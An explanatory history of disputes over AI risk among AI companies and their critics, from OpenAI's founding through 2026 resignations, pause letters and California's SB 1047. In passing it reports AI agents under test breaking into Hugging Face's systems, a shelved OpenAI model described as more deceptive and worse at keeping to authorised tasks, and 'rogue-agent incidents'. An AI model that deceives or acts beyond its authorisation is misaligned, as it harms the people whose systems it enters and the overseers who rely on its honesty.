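When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, it acquired many of the people then trying to build general AI. Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX and had invested in DeepMind, did not trust Google's leaders with the AI they might build. He had argued about AI with his friend Larry Page, Google's co-founder. The physicist Max Tegmark heard them at a party in Napa Valley and described the argument in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. Page said that digital minds were the natural next step in evolution and that setting them free would almost certainly turn out well, much as Yudkowsky had believed in 1997. Musk kept asking why he was so sure they would not destroy everything people care about. Page called him "speciesist", meaning that he thought less of a mind because it was made of silicon.

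Musk has often told this story, including in his 2024 legal complaint against OpenAI, where he dated the argument to about 2013. The New York Times dated it to 2015. Neither witness was neutral, since Tegmark's institute had received $10 million from Musk for AI safety research. Page has said little about the argument in public.

Emails from the time are better evidence of why OpenAI began. Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk on 25 May 2015 that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In June he proposed a laboratory that would build the first general AI and treat safety as "a first-class requirement". He and Musk announced OpenAI in December as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges. Their co-founders included Greg Brockman, a software engineer,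 and Ilya Sutskever, a leading neural-network researcher who left Google to join them.

OpenAI's founders said publicly that they would share their research widely, but they had doubts within weeks. In January 2016 Sutskever warned the others by email that if AI could suddenly improve itself, open publication might help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe AI first. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to success, and Musk agreed.

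### Who would control it

By 2017 the founders had decided that a non-profit could not raise enough money for the computers they needed. They discussed setting up a company, and Musk wanted to be its chief executive, hold most of the shares and control its first board. On 20 September Sutskever, writing for Brockman and himself, told Musk that this would give him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He wrote that they had started OpenAI to prevent an AI dictatorship, so they should not create a structure that would allow Musk to become a dictator. In the same email he asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

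Musk answered that he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to keeping it a non-profit. He then proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, and left in 2018 after failing to win over the other leaders, according to Fox Business' *Federal jury delivers verdict on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. In 2019 the others set up a company under the non-profit's control, capped its investors' returns, and took $1 billion from Microsoft.

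Everyone in this quarrel agreed that general AI could be dangerous. That belief made them fight harder over control, because each side thought the other might misuse enormous power. Money mattered too. In private notes from 2017, later used as evidence in court, Brockman asked himself what it would take to make him a billionaire.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk first sued OpenAI in February 2024, dropped that case in June and filed a new one in federal court in August. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, and he accused Altman and Brockman of shifting to making money behind his back, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI's founders replied that he had known of the plans all along. Their lawyers called the lawsuit an attempt to slow down a competitor to xAI, the AI company Musk started in 2023. Musk denied this, though The Next Web's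 *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* says the timing of his filings did little to help him.

The trial began in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed his claims.

Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal. Because he sued in August 2024, he would lose on both claims if he had known about the alleged wrongs before August 2021. He testified that he understood the full extent of OpenAI's transformation only in 2023. But the jury found that he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026).

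The jurors therefore never decided whether OpenAI's founders had misused Musk's donations or broken their promises to him. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* notes that those questions would have come next. The verdict doesn't show whether OpenAI kept to its mission. Musk said he would appeal. The judge thought the jury had substantial evidence for its finding and told the court she had been ready "to dismiss on the spot", as Fortune (2026) reported. In June, a different judge dismissed a separate lawsuit in which xAI had accused OpenAI of stealing its trade secrets.

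### The founding of Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left in December 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues who had worked on GPT-3, the company's large language model. They founded Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, who had earlier supported both MIRI and DeepMind, led its first investment round, which raised $124 million.

The evidence about this break is thinner and comes mostly from later interviews, because nobody has had to produce Anthropic's founding emails in court. ABC15 reports that the founders cited concerns about governance. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that the group had not left over Microsoft's investment or the sale of products, and pointed out that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself. He said it is unproductive to argue with somebody else's vision, and better to take people you trust and pursue your own.

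Sutskever gave a less flattering account in October 2025, when Musk's lawyers questioned him under oath. He said that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and had wanted Brockman to go. Sutskever was a head of research at the time, so he had a stake in that dispute. But his testimony fits Amodei's account reasonably well, because both describe people who no longer trusted their leaders to make the important decisions. Anthropic's founders had long been sincerely worried about risk, and several had worked on AI safety for years. That worry explains why they cared so much about who was in charge, but they might have stayed if they had been in charge themselves.

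### The case for careful builders

OpenAI and Anthropic both began with an argument that Altman had outlined in his email to Musk. According to this argument, somebody will build general AI soon, whatever any one group does, and how well it turns out depends partly on how careful the leading builders are. People who take the danger seriously should therefore be among them. Anthropic's 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* added that researchers need access to the most capable models to study their dangers, and that a leading company can influence laws and industry practices.

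The main objection is that every new company speeds up the race. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is *a* if the careful company finishes first and *b* if one of its rivals does. Let *q* be the chance that the careful company finishes first if it enters. Suppose also that its entry makes everyone hurry, and so lowers the chance of a good outcome by *d* whoever wins. Entering the race helps only when:

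*q*(*a* − *b*) > *d*

With invented figures of 60 per cent for *a*, 40 per cent for *b* and 25 per cent for *q*, the careful company adds five percentage points. If the harm from hurrying is greater than that, the company should stay out. Founders have strong reasons to think well of themselves, and one who overestimates how much safer the company is than its rivals will make *a* − *b* too large. The benefit also shrinks if the new company mainly takes the lead from another careful one. OpenAI's founders wanted to beat Google because they thought Google careless, and Anthropic's founders then competed with OpenAI.

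The history of ChatGPT suggests that *d* is not zero. Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 but didn't release it to the public, partly to avoid speeding up the race. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that OpenAI's leaders heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot that autumn and decided to release their own quickly, partly because of them. If that report is right, Anthropic sped up OpenAI's release even while holding back its own. ChatGPT came out on 30 November and set off a rush of investment across the industry.

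Anthropic's defenders reply that one company adds little speed to a race that Google, Microsoft and China would run anyway. OpenAI would probably have released a chatbot within months in any case. The defenders also argue that Anthropic has made other companies safer. In September 2023 it published a policy linking its models' capabilities to the safeguards they would need, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within nine months. Anthropic deserves some of the credit, but so do METR, the independent evaluator that had proposed the idea, and the British government, which asked companies for such policies before its AI summit that November.

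Companies could also reduce *d* by promising to stop racing under certain conditions. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building general AI first, and to help it instead. It said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI's leaders would decide whether a rival qualified, and they had the most to lose from saying that one did. OpenAI has never announced that any rival qualified.

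### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid". The board belonged to the non-profit and owed its duty to humanity, not to investors. Many people assumed the directors had seen something frightening in the laboratory.

Sutskever's testimony suggests a different reason for Altman's removal. Sutskever, then a director, had sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. Most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever conceded that he had not checked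 some of the claims with the people they concerned, and that the board had rushed the process because its members were inexperienced.

The directors lost within five days. Brockman resigned, and Microsoft offered jobs to everyone who wanted to leave. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Besides personal reasons to want Altman back, the staff had a financial one, because they had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. That weekend the board also discussed merging with Anthropic and putting its leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he had been very unhappy about the idea, and the merger did not happen. Altman returned on 22 November under a new board, which kept only one of the directors who had dismissed him.

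The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the firm had concluded the old board acted because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published a summary but not the full report. Still, Sutskever's memo supports the main finding, and Emmett Shear, the board's interim chief executive, also wrote that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

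The directors themselves could not separate candour from safety so easily, because a board that cannot rely on its chief executive has no good way to judge how dangerous the company's work is. One of them, Helen Toner, said in May 2024 that Altman had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that they had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had been released. If her account is accurate, the directors had a sound reason to act. But they told the public almost none of it, and the staff had to choose between supporting an unexplained decision and protecting their jobs.

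### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike, a safety researcher formerly of DeepMind. Its goal was to find a way, within four years, to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had "secured to date", an amount that would become a smaller share of the total as the company acquired more. If the total tripled each year, to use a hypothetical rate, the promised amount would be 6.7 per cent of it after one year and 0.25 per cent after four.

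The team's first major paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, came out that December and tested a small version of the problem people will face in supervising machines more capable than they are. The researchers trained GPT-4 on the answers of a much weaker model, roughly at the level of GPT-2, mistakes included. With a technique that encouraged it to trust its own confident answers, GPT-4 performed about as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks, far better than the weaker model. The result was encouraging, but GPT-4 still did worse than it would have if trained on correct answers, and the experiment could not cover a model that deliberately hides what it knows.

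Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The journalist Jeremy Kahn later reported in Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received its promised share of computing power and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI has not published figures that would confirm or refute this. Leike's statement deserves weight because he had managed the team's computing power himself and made the statement as he left.

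This break was more directly about risk than the other three. Money was part of it, since a computer used for safety research can't also be used to train the next product. In the same month, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that departing employees would lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, had refused to sign. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from the promise.

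Other safety staff left more quietly. In August, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that about half of the roughly thirty people working on the safety of general AI had gone, though he could not speak for all of them. He thought OpenAI was fairly close to building general AI but not ready for the consequences, and he described a "chilling effect" on publishing research about the risks. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reported that Miles Brundage, who advised on how ready the company and the world were for general AI, resigned in October. OpenAI dissolved his team too.

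Some later departures had little to do with extinction, and counting them as warnings about human survival would overstate how many insiders have given one. An economist left after accusing OpenAI of playing down research on job losses, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics, resigned in March 2026 because OpenAI had agreed to supply the US Defense Department before properly defining the limits on use.

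### Coxon and Hubinger

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic with a long post on X. "Neither company is acting responsibly", he wrote. He said that OpenAI's staff had not fully taken in the stakes, while Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). In his view, the argument that careful people should build AI had become an excuse.

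Two senior researchers still at Anthropic then backed him. Evan Hubinger, who led its alignment science team, wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance of this within the next decade above 10 per cent. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes his belief that Anthropic was "trying its best", but he said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, another team leader, said more senior employees tended to be more worried.

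A 10 per cent risk over ten years is about 1 per cent a year, if it is spread evenly. Nobody measured that risk, and there are no past extinctions by AI from which to calculate it. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, noted that Hubinger also considered current models low-risk. His estimate therefore depends on what companies build next. Nolan compares his estimate with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 10 per cent chance of disaster from losing control of AI. That question set no ten-year limit, so Hubinger was more pessimistic than the comparison suggests.

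The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of spreading fear without evidence of specific, correctable negligence, Fortune (2026) reported. The criticism is fair, because Coxon mostly described beliefs and incentives. But his central claim was that the people building AI thought it might kill everyone, and Hubinger and Marks were good witnesses to that. Other critics suspected marketing, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity would have vested. He therefore gained nothing from a higher share price, but the suspicion about people who stayed remains.

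X counted more than 100 million views of Coxon's post within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with 6.1 million for Leike's post in 2024 and about a million for that of Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026. The argument had hardly changed, so the difference in reach is little evidence of which of them was right. Circumstances had changed more, because in July AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People outside the industry now had a recent example of what the researchers were worried about.

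### Robinson and the shelved model

On 28 September Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Journal, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

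OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is the best evidence from 2026 that a company's safety staff can stop a product. It also put OpenAI at a disadvantage, since its competitors kept releasing models. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself, so it could also have chosen to release the model.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches, announced his resignation days later in an essay in The Atlantic. After three and a half years, he thought AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He objected to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, watching for problems and fixing them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him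 as writing that this practice "guarantees periodic failures", which he believed grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted the kind of care that people take with nuclear power plants. OpenAI replied that it was continuing to strengthen its safety practices.

Robinson's objection is stronger than a general complaint about haste. OpenAI has learned about many kinds of misuse by watching users, but Bostrom's 2002 objection to trial and error still applies to a disaster nobody survives. The disagreement is partly over whether people will keep getting warnings from small failures before a large one. The shelving came before Robinson's essay was published on 3 October, so it cannot have been a response to the essay, and he resigned despite the shelving.

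### Whether to stay

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he writes that his colleagues thought less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, but that they might take part in enormous harm if they continued. The argument for continuing applies the case for careful builders to one person's job, and it has the same weakness, because it assumes that a careful employee changes what the company does more than he or she speeds the company up.

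The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, no longer accepts that assumption. On 8 October Bengio (2026) published an open letter on the news site Transformer to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He asked anyone who put safety first to leave the leading companies. He admitted that insiders have far more information and resources than outsiders, and said he was not judging those who stayed. But he thought company safety work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes came second to releasing the next model. He also rejected the claims that America must build such AI before China does and that each company must build it before the others, because none of them was ready to do so safely.

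Bengio admitted that he had once minimised the danger himself because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. He also had an interest in recruiting, since he runs LawZero, a Montreal non-profit trying to design AI that will not scheme against its users. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it.

The likely result of his advice depends on who follows it. If only the most worried people leave, the companies keep building with less worried staff, and there may be nobody like Jain left to hold back the next model. If enough experts leave together, the companies might have to slow down, because skilled researchers are scarce. Hubinger's decision to stay makes sense if he expects the first result, and Bengio's letter makes sense as an attempt to bring about the second.

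Paul Christiano moved in the opposite direction from Benton. He had led OpenAI's alignment work before leaving in 2021, and he joined the company's board and its safety committee the same week Coxon resigned. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him as writing that if people built superintelligence without better alignment, he expected them to "permanently lose control of it". Unlike a departing researcher, a director can question a chief executive and vote to remove one. But the events of 2023 suggest that such a vote works only if staff and investors accept it.

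### What the departures changed

The departures spread safety research across more organisations. Leike joined Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, within two weeks of leaving and continued his work on supervising systems more capable than people. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, whose only planned product was a safe superintelligence. Kokotajlo started a group that publishes forecasts about AI, and Brundage founded an institute to promote outside audits. Benton joined METR, which Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI researcher, had started. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, became chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute.

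Most of these people changed employers but continued research they had already begun. Outside evaluation is the clearest exception. An evaluator's findings are more believable if the company being tested does not pay the evaluator's salary, and former insiders know what to ask for. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack showed that such work was possible, though it required OpenAI's cooperation. Benton wants companies to be required to report safety incidents and near-misses, disclose how fast their models are improving, and let independent assessors check their safety policies.

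Those policies still leave the main decisions to the companies. In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outran its safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced this with a weaker promise to delay development if its leaders thought both that Anthropic was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to stop alone while competitors raced ahead. In April 2025 OpenAI had similarly allowed itself to relax some requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first check that any such change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and would announce the change.

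These exceptions follow from the case for careful builders. If a careful company does good only by staying near the front, it can't commit to a rule that would make it fall behind. But a promise with such an exception lapses when rivals are close behind, which is the situation Anthropic and OpenAI now describe. Benton thinks the companies could agree to restrain themselves together, but warns that such an agreement might currently break competition law.

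Warnings from departing staff quickly changed how OpenAI treated its critics, and eleven days after Leike published his complaints, the company announced a new board safety committee. There is less evidence that the warnings slowed development. Both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in 2026, but Nolan attributes this partly to the rogue-agent incidents and partly to a July letter signed by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, most of whom kept their jobs. OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August.

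Anthropic's investors were not put off either. On 19 November it raised more than $81 billion in the largest public share sale on record, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

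## Accelerationists, pause advocates and public opinion since 2022

Most of the people who quarrelled at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that AI might kill everyone. In 2022 a group of mostly anonymous technology workers on Twitter began to mock that belief. They called their movement effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The name was a play on effective altruism, the charitable movement whose donors had funded much of the research on AI risk. The best known of the group posted as "Beff Jezos". In December 2023 Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google and then founded the computer hardware company Extropic.

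Verdon and his allies argued from physics that living things and economies survive by capturing energy and using it up, and that those that do so more effectively tend to spread. They concluded that people should help this process along by building more intelligent machines, and wrote that they had no special loyalty to biological life. Even if the physics is right, the fact that something tends to happen is not a reason to want it. They also argued, more practically, that safety rules would leave a few companies and governments in control of AI, which they considered the greater danger.

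The movement gained a much richer ally in Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI companies. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) called for the "conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development" and listed Beff Jezos first among his patron saints. He described a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" against technology and listed its names, beginning with "existential risk". Fortune (2023) read the manifesto mainly as a defence of libertarian capitalism.

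Andreessen wrote that any slowing of AI would cause deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved was "a form of murder". Max More had made a milder version of this argument for his proactionary principle. The argument works only if AI does not kill more people than it saves, and Andreessen gave no estimate of that risk in the manifesto. In an essay four months earlier, he had called the fear that AI would kill people a category error, arguing that AI is computer code and has no goals or wish to survive. That description was reasonable for a program that only answers questions, but it fits poorly with the agents that companies now train to pursue goals over many steps.

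He also cited an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors keep only about 2 per cent of the value their technology creates, which is a good reason to think that investors put too little money into useful inventions. But inventors also bear little of the harm from a disaster, since a company whose product killed a billion people could lose no more than its own value. The gap between what inventors gain and what society gains is therefore an argument for developing safe technologies quickly and dangerous ones cautiously.

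### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered the manifesto six weeks later in an essay called *My techno-optimism*. He agreed that technology had done enormous good and that delaying it did harm, but he has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at around 10 per cent. He proposed speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software. He called this "d/acc", in which the d stands mainly for "defensive" but also for "decentralised" and "democratic".

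The idea is close to Bostrom's differential technological development, but Buterin put more weight on keeping power dispersed. He pointed to Switzerland, where mountains had helped people defend themselves without a strong central ruler. If defence is easy, people need an authority less to protect them from one another.

Better vaccines and software would help against people who misuse AI, but they might do little against a superintelligence. Buterin acknowledged this in a second essay in January 2025. As a last resort, he suggested a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI chips would need weekly authorisation from several international bodies, which could authorise either all of the chips or none, so that nobody could switch off only their rivals. This rule partly addresses the old extropian worry about central control, but the scheme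 would still require a new international authority with power over every major data centre.

### Three open letters

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic want to build superintelligence with safeguards. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in 2024 that powerful AI might bring fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology in five to ten years, and that he worked on the risks because they stood in the way of that future. Others want a pause, including Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur who founded PauseAI in 2023 to campaign for a treaty that would halt the training of the most powerful systems until researchers knew how to control them.

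In March 2023 Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio and Musk. No laboratory paused, and Musk registered his own AI company the same month the letter appeared. Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought the letter asked for far too little.

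Companies can also keep buying chips during a short pause in training. If the computing power used to train the largest models grew at a hypothetical rate of four times a year, the first model trained after a six-month pause could use twice as much as the last one before it. That model would be no larger than what companies would have built by then without a pause. But researchers would have missed the chance to study the smaller models that would have come in between, so the pause would be worthwhile only if they used the six months well.

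In May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed it, as did Hinton and Bengio. They could all agree because it committed no one to any action. Britain announced its AI safety summit eight days later. The statement probably helped, but the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis the week before it came out.

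The October 2025 statement was much more specific. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. More than 100,000 people signed, including Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Tegmark says he invited the head of every leading American AI company to sign and that none did. The companies continued to build more capable models.

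### Whether the safety community has split in two

Tegmark then argued that the AI safety community had itself divided. In his account, members of Camp A think superintelligence is inevitable and would rather their own company or country built it first, while members of Camp B think racing to build it is the danger. He wrote that Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments and Camp B wants binding standards like those for medicines. Many people from both camps had signed the 2023 statement, but he thought the 2025 statement separated them.

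He was right about the chief executives. His description of Camp A's politics is less accurate, because some people who help build advanced AI have campaigned for binding laws. Jan Leike publicly supported California's proposed safety law while working at Anthropic, and Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that lobbies for regulation.

Dividing people into accelerationists and pause advocates also leaves little room for those who would stop under some conditions. In an informal online poll of effective altruists, which drew only 39 votes, 13 per cent wanted general AI never to be built, 26 per cent wanted a pause now, 21 per cent wanted one if a particular event or threshold came, and 31 per cent preferred other regulation. Only 5 per cent wanted to speed up AI in a safe American laboratory. A critic replied that the movement's money and influence supported building AI, which the poll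 could not measure because no large donors took part.

A refusal to sign is also ambiguous. Someone might share Tegmark's fear but think a ban would be unenforceable, or doubt that scientists could agree on the safety of a machine nobody had built. Tegmark reported that an employee of a leading company would have signed if not for the professional consequences. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a range of competing factions, including critics such as Timnit Gebru, who think that talk of extinction distracts from harms people already suffer.

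### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the idea that AI would take over the world "preposterously ridiculous".

Researchers call a personal estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe a "p(doom)". *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists LeCun at 0 per cent, Hinton at about 50 and Yudkowsky at almost 100, and calls such figures "guesstimates". Hinton has also given a range of 10 to 20 per cent, which he says allows for the views of less worried colleagues.

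LeCun argues that the wish to dominate evolved in social animals and has no necessary connection with intelligence. He says engineers would choose a machine's objectives and build in limits, improving them step by step as they did with jet engines. Hinton replies that more control would help a machine achieve almost any goal. LeCun's answer depends on engineers being able to give a machine exactly the objectives they intend, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

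He also doubted that language models would improve much. In January 2022 he said that no model trained only on text would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots could correctly say what happens to the object. The mistake is a reason to discount his forecasts of how quickly AI will improve, but it does not show that capable machines will seek power.

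### What AI researchers believe

In autumn 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, conducted the largest survey of AI researchers, covering 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Some estimated the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and their median answer was 5 per cent. Others estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI, and their median was 10 per cent. Losing control is only one way the disaster could happen, so the second figure should not be higher than the first. The difference suggests that many researchers do not hold a precise estimate and that the wording of the question affects their answers.

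Severin Field tried to find out why experts disagree. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a major machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent (about ten people) were safety researchers. The table gives the share of all respondents who agreed with each statement, followed by each group's average on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

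| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General AI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
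| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found two clusters of belief among experts. Some see AI as a tool that people can control, and others as an agent that people may not be able to control. The groups were fairly close on whether machines would try to preserve themselves, but differed much more on whether people could simply switch such a machine off.

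He suspects that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Sixty-three per cent of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to Omohundro's idea that machines with different goals would seek similar means. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", the supervision of systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, so the concern may have come first. The link is also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief.

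Field also gave each participant one of four short texts to read, including an excerpt from Bill Joy's 2000 essay and a news article that did not mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the shift could have been due to chance. The experiment gave no sign that a good argument quickly changes an expert's mind, though it could have missed a modest effect because only 87 people got past this stage.

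### California's SB 1047

The dispute reached lawmakers in February 2024, when California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power. In June an expert at the RAND Corporation told TIME that no existing system met both conditions. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and be able to shut down models they controlled. Developers could also have been liable for some disasters.

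The bill divided AI's supporters in ways that their financial interests only partly explain. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Musk supported it (Fortune, 2024), although it would have applied to his own company. After it was amended, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. LeCun opposed it, as did Andrew Ng, who had founded Google's Brain team, and the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation". More than a hundred employees of AI companies also backed it, warning of biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure in a statement quoted in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

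According to The Markup (2024), more than 130 start-up founders and the investor Y Combinator complained that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech". Supporters answered that hardly any start-up spends $100 million on one model. A better objection was that companies such as Meta, which publish their models for anyone to download, could not recall a copy that someone had altered but might still be sued if that person used it to cause a disaster. Some opponents criticised the people behind the bill. Fortune (2024) reported that Garry Tan, who ran Y Combinator, dismissed a list of its supporters with the words "EA just doing EA things", a reference to effective altruism.

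The legislature passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

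His point about size has some merit. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds a year, a developer could match today's largest model in three years with a twenty-seventh of the computing power. But the bill would have let a new state board change the threshold, and it left small models out partly to reassure the start-ups that opposed it. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which gives the supporters' side, raised a good objection to regulating uses instead of models: a terrorist who adapts a model to make a weapon will not obey rules about its use.

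The same blog suggests that Newsom vetoed the bill to please wealthy donors, especially the investor Ron Conway, who had helped him survive a recall vote in 2021. It relies on anonymous supporters of the bill and cites no document or witness showing what persuaded him. Newsom did appoint experts to advise on new rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). A year later he signed a narrower law that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

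Some of the bill's supporters wanted to respond to the veto by allying with unions and others who disliked AI for their own reasons. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed the bill, urged them not to. He considered the safety movement broadly "pro-science, techno-optimist" and a long-term friend of technological progress. He thought its members had more in common with people like him than with allies who would back anything that hurt AI.

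### The 2026 midterm elections

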